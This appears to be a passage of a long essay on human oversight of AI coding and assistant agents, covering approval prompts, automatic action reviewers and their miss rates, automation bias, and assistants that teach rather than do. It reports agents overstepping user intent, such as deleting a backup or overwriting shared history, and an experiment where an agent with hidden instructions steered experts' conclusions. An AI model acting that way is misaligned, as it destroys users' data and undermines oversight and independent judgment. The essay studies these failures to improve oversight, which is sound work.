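Other explanations fit too. A user who approves each step has less reason to interrupt, because refusing a prompt already stops the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption is a safety measure. People stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7 percent.

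Monitoring also works only if someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Interrupting an assistant does not undo a deletion either, as Yue found when she ran to her computer.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to automatic review is that it misses some harmful actions. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and the reviewer let about nine (17 percent) through. It had usually identified the danger in those cases but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the PR's shared history.

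Anthropic could have caught more harmful actions with a stricter reviewer, but this would have interrupted the work more often and brought back some of the frustration that led people to switch off the prompts. The reviewer makes a quick first pass and then reconsiders whatever that pass flagged. The first pass alone missed only 6.6 percent of the actions it should have blocked, but it would also have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in ordinary use, compared with 0.4 percent for both passes together.

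Anthropic replies that the miss rate has to be compared with what the user would otherwise do. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who skips all checks, but the company concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. Later versions do better, but Anthropic still says in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

Some misses happen because the reviewer can't see what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which usually removes files a program can rebuild but could delete the source code in another project, because its effect depends on a separate file. The researchers ran commands in a disposable copy of the project and showed a reviewing model what had changed. In their tests, this prevented far more harm than judging the text of the command. They didn't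 test auto mode with Anthropic's own reviewing model, so their figures don't give the product's failure rate. A person who sees only `make clean` in an approval prompt can't see its effects either, so this is an argument for showing effects to whoever decides.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objects to relying on a model's judgment at all, because protections based on AI are "non-deterministic by nature". The same action might pass one time and not the next, and no one can list in advance everything the reviewer will allow. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Trębacz and colleagues agree that such reviewers will not provide deterministic guarantees.

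By August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it had missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's results.

People are not deterministic either, so this objection is a weak argument for approval prompts. It does show why automatic review should operate within fixed limits. A sandbox would have kept the disk agent away from the backup if the backup was outside the permitted folders. But if the user had given the agent access to the whole home folder, as a disk cleanup might require, the sandbox would have let it delete the backup as well as the cache. Anthropic also finds sandboxes laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. Sandboxes and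 automatic review work best together, and both Anthropic and Amazon let users combine them.

With automatic review, the user also no longer sees each action before it happens. Kiro marks such actions "Approved for you", and Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, which the user can approve for another try. That list is less useful for finding mistakes, since the harmful actions are the ones the reviewer let through. To find those, the user has to read the session's history or inspect the results, which again takes attention, though at a time the user can choose. Checking afterwards is often good enough for a code edit, but it is too late for a message already sent to a customer.

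Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the systems a business runs on. This advice depends on users recognising those changes. Jason Lemkin's team didn't realise that their app used one database for both testing and live data, so they might not have known when to review. Users who know which commands matter can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask about them even in auto mode.

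## The case for informing without recommending

Approval prompts and automatic review both come after the assistant has chosen an action. Some researchers who study how people work with machines think that, in risky work, the machine should often stop earlier and report the situation without recommending what to do. They worry that a recommendation biases people's judgment towards it, so people given a wrong one can do worse than people given no help.

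When a user's disk is full, an assistant can list the folders without recommending any for deletion. A user who reads "old-phone, 30 GB" and has to decide what to do with it may well remember the photos in it. If the assistant instead opens with "I suggest deleting the cache and the old phone backup", the user sees the same folder names but has the easier task of judging whether the suggestion sounds sensible.

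### Status and command displays in the cockpit

Aircraft icing is a good test because the right response depends on the diagnosis. The pilot should lower the nose if ice on the wings causes a stall (a sudden loss of lift), but should usually pull it up if ice makes the tail stall. Advice for the wrong kind of stall therefore makes the problem worse.

In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display showing the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the type of icing was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

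Accurate information helped pilots using either display. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than the group with no aid, especially when they used the command display or faced unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk fields such as medicine and space flight, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Nine pilots per group is a small sample. The result also gives only limited support to informing without recommending, because false information did harm even without a command. And these were trained pilots, who knew what to do once they had a diagnosis. Someone who didn't know how to recover from a tail stall would gain little from learning that there was ice on the tail.

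The same sensors can support every kind of help. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe plans for a smart icing system that would run the ice protection automatically and, in severe icing, adapt the flight controls. A wrong diagnosis by such a system could change how the aircraft flies before the crew had questioned it.

### Routine work and the day the machine fails

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. They ordered the designs in each experiment by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse. They also had less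 situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what was likely to happen next.

The harm was most likely when designs moved from helping people analyse information to helping them select an action, which is almost exactly the distinction between informing and recommending. One plausible reason is that people who choose for themselves have to understand the situation first, and can use that understanding when the machine stops working.

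The method ranks designs by degree of automation, ranks the outcomes by whether they differed significantly, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. A tiny difference in a large experiment can therefore count for more than a big difference in a small one, so the method can't show how large the harm is. Jamieson and Skraaning, who re-examined the findings from complex work environments, doubt that such rankings can support any conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. Still, the direction of the effect matches what happened to the pilots.

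### Automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by agreeing to delete the phone backup. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine didn't point it out, such as a large folder the assistant left off its list.

Onnasch and colleagues note that people become complacent when highly reliable automation works properly for a long time before its first failure. A user whose assistant has handled 200 folders correctly has little reason to look closely at the next one.

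Explanations help less than designers hoped. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation because it takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of the machine's competence and use it to decide whether to follow its recommendations. An explanation can therefore increase trust even if nobody checks whether it is right.

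Another possible cause is anchoring, the pull of the first number or proposal on later judgments, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In one experiment, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the prices influenced the agents as much as they did students. Most of the agents denied this influence and credited their professional judgment, while the students acknowledged it.

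Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, questions whether the term suits AI advice. The doubt is reasonable because a classic anchoring experiment used a number from a rigged wheel of fortune, which had no bearing on the answer, whereas advice from a good assistant is usually informative. Following such advice is a mistake only when the person had good reason not to, so researchers have to look separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong.

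### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an online study with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the questions.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once, some with a note on how confident the AI was. The remaining designs were "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments to make people think. One made people choose first and then let them revise their answer, one hid the advice until they clicked a button, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The last column is estimated from the other two.

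| Help | All questions | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Advice with a forcing design | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

Wrong advice cut correct answers from 49 to 8 percent, even though everyone could see the same picture. The forcing designs recovered less than half of that loss. Deciding first did no better or worse than the button or the delay, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to a design that is less work for the user.

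Forcing people to think also seems to have made them miss some correct answers when the AI was right, which is why the totals are almost equal. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, forcing them to think would lose about five correct answers per hundred questions and gain about one. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did much more damage than ignoring good advice, as it would when the advice concerns the only copy of someone's photos.

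When the advice was wrong, people also tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore pick the one in which users catch the fewest errors.

### What people learn from an explanation alone

All the AI designs in that experiment included a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what happens without one. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, so the researchers could measure what people knew beforehand, how well they did with help and what they remembered afterwards without it.

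The three experiments used different kinds of help from a simulated AI that was always right. A gain of 0.34 means that people closed roughly a third of the gap between their first score and full marks. For comparison, the last column shows how much the same people learned about other facts when they had no AI help and were only told whether their answer was correct.

| Help | Gain while helped | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards without AI help |
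|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than no AI help. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people learn more when given only a fact because they have to work out what follows from it, a step they can skip when given an answer.

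The researchers had also expected that deciding before seeing the AI's answer would help people learn. They suggest that people who had already decided may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer instead of combining its explanation with what they knew. Making users commit to an answer first may therefore protect them from some bad advice without teaching them anything.

However, the explanation was more like a tutor's hint than neutral information. A participant comparing two meals might read that avocados are a significant source of fat. The computer had the answer and selected the one fact that pointed to it. The finding is therefore better evidence for hints than for a plain list of folder sizes, which leaves the user to work out what matters.

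The study also doesn't show how people handle a misleading explanation. The median session in the first experiment took six minutes, so what people remembered a week later is unknown. The design that left out the recommendation used green arrows to draw attention to the explanation, while the arrows in the other designs pointed to the answer. This may account for part of the difference in results.

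### When an agent favours one side

Agents built on language models give advice throughout a task, often on questions with no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that experts who delegate work still make the decisions that matter. It describes an experiment from *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to recommend either extending the programme to all farms or ending it.

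In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), each analyst faced four choices that a competent person could make either way. They included whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, and whether to weight farms equally or by how much they produce. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the AI agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

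The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's view on the final recommendation, set by a separate coin flip, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But the agent could largely influence the conclusion through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its leanings on those choices predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

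The agent seldom explained why an expert might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that in 77 percent of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed.

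More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent. They may have been persuaded, and a person who adopts a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. But whether an expert was persuaded or just went along makes little difference to anyone who relies on the expert's signature as evidence of a second opinion.

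The researchers had told the agent to take sides, which probably made its influence stronger than usual. The analysts also knew the statistical methods but not farming. But an agent without such instructions also favors certain choices. KIberblick describes a check in which an agent with no assigned view made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. If many analysts work with the same model, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement.

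The experiment had no group in which the agent presented both options and recommended neither, so it measures how strongly one-sided advice influences experts, but not how much a balanced summary would reduce that influence. The researchers propose that agents make the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Making the case for each option looks more promising, because analysts often abandoned positions they had already taken. Users can already try this by following Turner's suggestion to add a standing instruction to `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read, telling the agent to state such choices openly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

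### A summary can mislead too

An assistant that recommends nothing still decides what the user sees. If it lists the phone backup under "files you haven't opened in three years", it comes close to recommending that the user delete it. If it sorts folders by size and shows only the top two, the user may never think about the backup. A coding agent has the same influence when it summarises its own changes.

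Neely (2026) describes this problem in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, using the example of Arca, a wealth manager whose agents prepare financial plans but cannot move money or write to clients. When an agent selects the evidence and ranks the options, the adviser is, in Neely's words, "deciding inside a frame the agent built". The adviser can reject the plan but can't easily see what the agent left out.

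Such selection can affect even very skilled people. In breast cancer screening, computer aids mark suspicious areas on a mammogram and leave the decision to the person reading it. In a study of 50 readers that The Transmitter describes, the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the aid. Perhaps they looked less carefully at areas it hadn't marked, which would be an error of omission.

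Withholding a recommendation can also deprive people of good advice. In the carbohydrate experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion would have found the right ingredient 75 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for people using the forcing designs. If all wrong answers are equally bad, those people would have done better by always following the AI.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网 on the Anthropic study, also compares the same analysis done with and without the agent. With the agent, 6 percent of analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55 percent without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. The agent wrote code as well as giving opinions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its recommendations. But they do show that an expert who avoids the agent to stay independent could work more slowly and be much more likely to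 make serious mistakes. An agent that did the calculations and laid out both sides of each choice might keep most of the benefit.

Novices given only a list of folders may not know what to do with it and could delete something they need. Even a well-chosen hint doesn't help everyone equally. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiment, people who enjoy mental effort gained 0.39 afterwards from explanations alone, compared with 0.26 for people who enjoy it less.

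### When to leave the choice open

Informing without recommending makes most sense when the cause of a problem is uncertain and the person has the knowledge and time to find it. Measurements and two possible causes may help a database engineer investigating a slow system more than an instruction to restart a server, because the engineer can check the causes against facts the assistant lacks, such as a change a colleague made that morning. The assistant should also report what it couldn't establish. For someone deciding whether to delete photos, "I found no other copy of these photos on this disk" is more useful than a recommendation or the file size alone.

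Experts may need only information, but we shouldn't assume that recommendations are harmless to them, because the analysts readily followed theirs. When someone's signature is supposed to represent independent judgment, as in a medical second opinion or a safety review, the assistant should withhold its view at least until the person has examined the evidence.

A recommendation is better when the person can't interpret the facts or doesn't have time to. Airliners carry a system that orders the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close, because a crew with seconds left can't work out how to avoid a collision from a traffic display. Recommendations also make sense when the assistant is very reliable and mistakes are easy to reverse.

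The same task can call for a recommendation about one item and only information about another. An assistant clearing a full disk could recommend deleting the cache but describe the phone backup without suggesting what to do with it.

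## The case for assistants that become less needed, and the case against

Someone whose disk fills up twice a year could ask an assistant for help every time and still not know how to clear it ten years later. On one view, this is a failure because good help should leave people able to do more alone, and an assistant should gradually stop helping with tasks its user has learned. On the opposing view, the user only wanted the disk cleared and can reasonably keep asking forever.

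### Help that builds ability

The idea that assistants should become less needed comes from research on teaching. In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The youngest mostly needed the tutor to draw them into the task and show them what to do, while the oldest mostly needed someone to check their work. The psychologists called this support scaffolding because it lets learners finish a task that would be too hard for them alone. They also warned that a child could come to depend too much on the tutor.

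People need skill when the assistant fails. A full disk might stop it from starting, and a laptop may have no network connection. People also need skill to supervise it. A user who doesn't know that `rm -r` bypasses the trash can't meaningfully approve a command that contains it.

Some skills also matter for their own sake. A pianist gains little from a machine that plays the piece better. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) make the related point that a junior researcher who lets AI produce the results and text may get a passable paper but misses the practice that would have made later papers better.

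A person could delegate 500 small tasks, each for a good reason, and lose a skill they would never have agreed to give up. Supporters of the first view want an assistant to notice this and say something, as a good human teacher would.

### The case for lasting reliance

People rely on tools all their lives, and mostly they are right to. Nobody expects an optician to wean patients off their glasses, and Pattie Maes was happy to leave her car to a mechanic. Dependence is a problem only if the help is likely to disappear or go wrong and the person would suffer as a result.

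Learning also takes time. Suppose that a user needs an hour to learn to clear a disk, and has a 5 percent chance each year of having to do it without help. If not knowing how would waste three hours, the skill saves an average of nine minutes a year and takes almost seven years to make up for the hour spent learning it. The user would probably have forgotten it by then. For a database engineer who faces the same 5 percent chance, but whose ignorance could prolong an outage by 100 hours, the skill saves an average of five hours a year.

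Some skills also lose their value as AI improves, so time spent learning them now may be wasted. Stanford AI Lab researchers reply that calculators did not make learning mathematics obsolete, and that people still need the principles of programming to understand, debug and adapt code that AI writes. That is a good argument for learning principles, but calculators did make it pointless for most people to look up logarithms in printed tables, and AI may make it pointless to memorise shell command options.

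Finally, withholding help can be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. An adult who asks for a command and gets a quiz instead has reason to be annoyed. The assistant usually doesn't know whether the user has a deadline in ten minutes or a tremor that makes typing painful. Compulsory lessons would be hardest on people with the least spare time.

The second view seems right about writing routine commands, and the first seems right about recognising bad ones. Someone who can't write `rm -r` from memory loses little while an assistant is available, but someone who can't read it depends entirely on imperfect checks such as automatic review. Reading a command also takes less time to learn than writing it.

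### How fading works

Withdrawing help at the right moment requires knowing what the user can do. *Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) describes a teaching strategy called worked example fading, in which learners first see complete examples and then get gradually less support. A shell assistant could apply this strategy to `du -h -d 1 ~`, which lists how much space each folder in the home folder uses. The command only reads the disk, so mistakes are unlikely to do much harm.

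| Level of help | What the assistant shows |
|---|---|
| Full command | `du -h -d 1 ~`, with an explanation of each part |
| Command with blanks | `du -h -d __ __` |
| Hint | "`du` measures folders. You only need to look one level down." |
| Silence | Nothing, unless the user asks |

The procedure is a loop:

1. The assistant estimates how likely it is that the user has the skill.
2. It chooses a level of help to match the estimate.
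3. When the task next comes up, it lets the user try without help.
4. It raises the estimate if the attempt succeeds and lowers it if the attempt fails.
5. It chooses the level again, which after a failure usually means restoring some help.

Filling in the blanks correctly doesn't count as an unaided success, because the user might be unable to start from an empty line. The user should also be able to ask for the full command at any time.

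The assistant could make this estimate with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for software that taught programming. The method treats a skill as something a person either has or lacks, and calculates the probability, called mastery, that they have it. It requires an initial value for mastery and three other probabilities. Slip is the chance that someone who has the skill makes a mistake, guess is the chance that someone who lacks it succeeds, and learning is the chance that someone who lacks it picks it up from one attempt.

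With *m* for mastery before the attempt, the updates are:

- After a success: *m* × (1 − slip) ÷ [*m* × (1 − slip) + (1 − *m*) × guess]
- After a failure: *m* × slip ÷ [*m* × slip + (1 − *m*) × (1 − guess)]
- Then, in both cases, the learning step: new *m* = *m* + (1 − *m*) × learning

Suppose mastery starts at 0.40, with a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.20 and learning of 0.15. If the user succeeds unaided, the first formula gives 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.25, which raises mastery to 0.79. A second unaided success raises it to 0.95, a common threshold for withdrawing help.

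The table continues the example through a failure and a recovery. We assume the assistant gives the full command below 0.50, a command with blanks from 0.50, a hint from 0.80, and nothing at 0.95 or above.

| Unaided attempt | Mastery after the attempt | Mastery after the learning step | Help available next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.40 | Full command |
| Success | 0.75 | 0.79 | Command with blanks |
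| Success | 0.94 | 0.95 | Silence |
| Failure | 0.71 | 0.76 | Command with blanks |
| Success | 0.93 | 0.94 | Hint |

The result depends heavily on the guess rate. In many shells, a user can press the up arrow to bring back an earlier command, and so succeed without knowing what it does. If this raises the guess rate to 0.50, the user needs five successes in a row, instead of two, to reach 0.95. An assistant that still used the lower guess rate would withdraw much too early.

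The basic method also does not account for forgetting. Two successes on the same afternoon count as much as two six months apart, although the second pair is much better evidence that the user will manage the task next year. An assistant for occasional tasks should therefore lower its estimate over time or test the user again after a long gap.

Even at a mastery of 0.95, the method predicts failure in about 13 percent of unaided attempts, because people who have the skill still make mistakes. That failure rate is acceptable for measuring folders but not for deleting them. For `rm -r`, the user could practise on a folder of disposable copies. The assistant should keep warning about permanent deletion however skilled the user becomes. Typing `du` correctly also doesn't show that someone can judge which folders to keep.

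### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about reliance

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is not in their interest.

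This leaves room for both views, because the assistant would normally do what it is asked, but the user's own goals can change that. The difficulty is inferring what users would endorse when they haven't said. Askell and Carlsmith warn that a technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, but they also call paternalism and moralising disrespectful. If a user asks for the same Git command for the twentieth time, concern for their long-term interests is a reason to offer to teach it, while avoiding paternalism is a reason to just give the command.

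OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, also contains material for both sides. In a section on real-world relationships in the October 2025 version, OpenAI wanted the assistant to help users "build tools" rather than make decisions for them. The example there is a person wondering whether to break up with a partner, so the passage is weak evidence that OpenAI wants ChatGPT to teach people shell commands.

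In a passage more relevant to everyday work, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization", among other things. This assumption must never override instructions. When a user asks for a command, an assistant could therefore add a line of explanation, but it could not withhold the command.

The document also covers a case in which the assistant does hold back. A developer has set it up as an algebra tutor for a ninth-grade student (about 14 years old) and told it to give hints but no solutions. When the student orders it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI wants it to keep guiding, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Paternalism is easier to defend here, since the user is a child in a class. The same ranking would let an employer impose hints on an adult who just wants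 to finish work. Whether that is fair depends on who would bear the consequences of the employee's lack of skill.

Both documents describe intended behaviour, which the models do not always follow, as both companies acknowledge.

### Learning modes as products

ChatGPT has a Study Mode, which asks guiding questions, helps students step by step and checks what they know. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17 that relies more heavily on Study Mode. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework, a reminder can redirect them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when Study Mode is on by default.

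OpenAI says its own early evaluation of tools like Study Mode showed promising gains in student performance, but its announcement gives no figures. Study Mode's questions and knowledge checks could be used for fading, which means reducing help as students improve. The announcement doesn't promise that, so Study Mode is better described as guiding students.

Sapoglu and Mohamed built a similar tool, VibeLearner, for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It has three modes. Socratic mode asks questions and withholds the solution, Hinted mode gives limited practical guidance, and Show-and-Tell mode explains step by step with small examples. The program repeats the chosen mode's rules with every request so that the model doesn't go back to giving answers.

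A comparison of VibeLearner with an ordinary assistant used the same language model for both, five common beginner mistakes and two simulated students. One student wrote that a loop was crashing at the end and asked for a fix. The ordinary assistant supplied corrected code, while VibeLearner, in Socratic mode, asked the student to trace the value of the loop's counter up to the last iteration. When the other student asked why the loop failed, VibeLearner explained the general rule but didn't correct the code.

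The test shows that a developer can make a model hold back answers just by changing its instructions. It can't show that anyone learns more, because no real students took part and a single expert judged the responses. VibeLearner doesn't adjust its modes to the learner's progress, which Sapoglu and Mohamed leave to future work. They accept that real students might find such a tool slow and restrictive.

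### Incentives to give the answer

A company that charges for each use earns less when its customers learn to manage alone. The incentive is less clear under a flat monthly subscription, because the company pays for the computing power each request uses and so profits most from customers who keep subscribing but ask for little. But a customer who has learned everything they wanted might cancel, so the company still has a reason to remain necessary. Learning can also increase demand, as when a user who has mastered simple scripts starts a project too big to finish alone.

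OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for the company as a goal, and in one example the assistant tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A rule against upselling is fairly easy to check, since anyone can ask the model which plan to buy, but it is much harder to tell whether a user benefited from asking for the same command a hundredth time.

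Even a company with no interest in making users dependent has to respond to their preferences, and users often prefer speed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company reduced one model's default thinking time in January 2026 because it had observed that "users prefer faster responses". The change was probably an improvement for most people, since they learn nothing by waiting for an answer. But a company that sets defaults this way would probably also drop hints and blanks, since both slow the user down.

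Companies don't always follow the incentive to keep people engaged. In March 2026 OpenAI changed another model to cut teasers such as "You'll never believe…", even though these could have kept some people in the conversation longer. People who aren't selling anything also tend to give answers. The Stanford AI Lab researchers found that inexperienced human tutors often just gave the solution when they were under time pressure and unsure how to help a struggling student.

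### When an easy option makes learning harder

In standard economics, a new option can't make a person worse off, because they can ignore it. Fudenberg and Levine question whether this holds for AI. In their model, resisting an easy option takes self-control, so the option can make a person worse off even if they never take it.

A researcher starts out unskilled and chooses a project in each period. A short project yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, while a long project yields more, but only in the next period. AI makes an unskilled researcher more likely to succeed. Working without AI lets the researcher become skilled from the next period on, and using AI prevents this. Skilled researchers always succeed and don't use AI.

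The value of a choice is today's expected return, plus the discounted return from the project in the next period, minus the effort of self-control. That effort is α × (*best* − *today*)², where *today* is the expected return today from the chosen option, *best* is the highest return today from any option, and α measures how hard the person finds resisting temptation. Because the gap is squared, resisting a temptation twice as large takes four times the effort.

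Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds 50 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with AI, a successful long project has a present value of 2, and α is 1. Without AI, a long project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5² = 0.75. When AI is available, the best immediate return rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the same project, still done alone, is worth only 0.5 × 2 − 0.8² = 0.36.

| Choice of an unskilled researcher | Value if AI is unavailable | Value if AI is available |
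|---|---|---|
| Short project alone | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Long project alone | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Short project with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long project with AI | – | 0.96 |

These values leave out the benefit of becoming skilled, which is worth 1.00 per period with these numbers. How much this benefit matters depends on the researcher's patience. The next table gives average values over time, weighted towards the present, with the long project's present value held at 2.

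| Weight on the next period, compared with this one | Average value without AI | Average value with AI available | What the researcher does when AI is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.960 | Uses AI for long projects and never becomes skilled |
| 90% | 0.975 | 0.960 | The same |
| 95% | 0.988 | 0.971 | Works alone and becomes skilled, but starts with a short project |

The impatient researcher in the first row is better off with AI despite never learning, which supports the case for lasting reliance. The researcher in the middle row also delegates everything, but would have been better off without access to AI. The researcher in the last row never uses AI but is still worse off for having access, because the temptation to use it makes the long project too unpleasant to start.

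Fudenberg and Levine use "blowing off" to mean delegating the long project, and "reversal" to mean switching to a short project without using AI. In other cases, the researcher is tempted to drop a long project and do a short one with AI. AI can even lead a researcher to become skilled by making it less attractive to stay unskilled, but this researcher is worse off too.

The model is theoretical, so it shows what follows if temptation works as assumed but doesn't measure how many people are affected. It also assumes that people learn nothing when they use AI. Fudenberg and Levine note that a well-structured AI tutor can improve exam results, which their model can't capture because it treats all AI use alike. The model therefore supports limits on delegating whole tasks to AI but gives no reason to limit assistants that guide users.

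For beginners, Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules and staged access, where people get AI for a kind of work once they have learned to do it. A company might have new engineers restore a few test databases by hand before giving them an agent that can do it. On this theory, removing the delegate button during training would work better than asking people not to press it.

### Letting users choose each time

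An obvious compromise is to let the user decide for each task, for example by offering two buttons, "Do it for me" and "Show me how". This avoids paternalism and uses information only the user has, such as whether they expect to need the skill again. If reliance is acceptable when people would endorse it on reflection, the assistant could ask them whether they do.

People have to choose in the middle of a task, which is a bad time to reflect. When the disk is full and a video call starts in five minutes, almost anyone would choose "Do it for me", and might do so every time for years. If Fudenberg and Levine are right, the button also makes learning harder for people who don't press it. Beginners may also not know which skills are worth having.

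People are also poor judges of which help teaches them. The Stanford AI Lab researchers describe an experiment in which people learned to park in a driving simulator. Personalised AI training encouraged some of them to practise reversing, which they found uncomfortable and frustrating. They rated this training as less helpful than other participants rated the standard training, but parked better afterwards. In another of the lab's experiments, people answered college chemistry questions with help from various language models, and the models they rated most helpful did not always lead to the most correct answers. The researchers attribute this to misplaced trust in confident, definitive wording.

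This resembles the carbohydrate experiment, where, when the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked most. But these studies measured ratings, and someone can dislike a lesson and still choose it. Some of the chemistry participants assumed that a less direct assistant was making them struggle on purpose, and one said the task might be less fun if the AI gave all the answers. Some Claude Code users also stop the agent once they have enough help to continue on their own.

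A better compromise is to have people choose in advance which skills they want to be taught, instead of deciding for each task. Study Hours work this way when teenagers set them for themselves, because they decide before the homework is in front of them. An adult could tell an assistant to teach them Git until the end of June and to do everything else without comment. The assistant would start with hints for Git, and the user could still get the full command by asking twice. Having to ask twice might be enough to discourage a careless choice, and it wouldn't leave anyone stuck before a deadline.

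Choices made in advance have their own bias. A person planning next month on a quiet Sunday doesn't have to do the work yet, and may sign up for far more lessons than they really want. It would be wrong to treat that ambitious plan as the person's true preference and a hurried choice on Tuesday as a lapse.

Researchers could test how often people delegate tasks they would rather have learned. They could let people delegate freely for a month, then show them a list of what they had handed over and ask which tasks they wished they had learned. They could then offer lessons on those tasks and record who took them. If few people named any tasks, or most ignored the lessons, there would be less reason to worry about assistants simply doing what users ask. If many people finished the lessons, it would make sense for an assistant to offer one after the third identical request, and to drop the subject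 if the user says no.

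## Do people catch errors when asked to approve?

When an assistant asks to run `rm -r ~/.cache ~/Backups/old-phone`, the approval prompt protects the phone backup only if the user reads the command, recognises the second folder and says no. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people refuse bad actions, with seemingly conflicting results. People refused about 14 percent of dangerous commands in one experiment, while people in the other who had to approve every action refused about 60 percent of those that went beyond their request.

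### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

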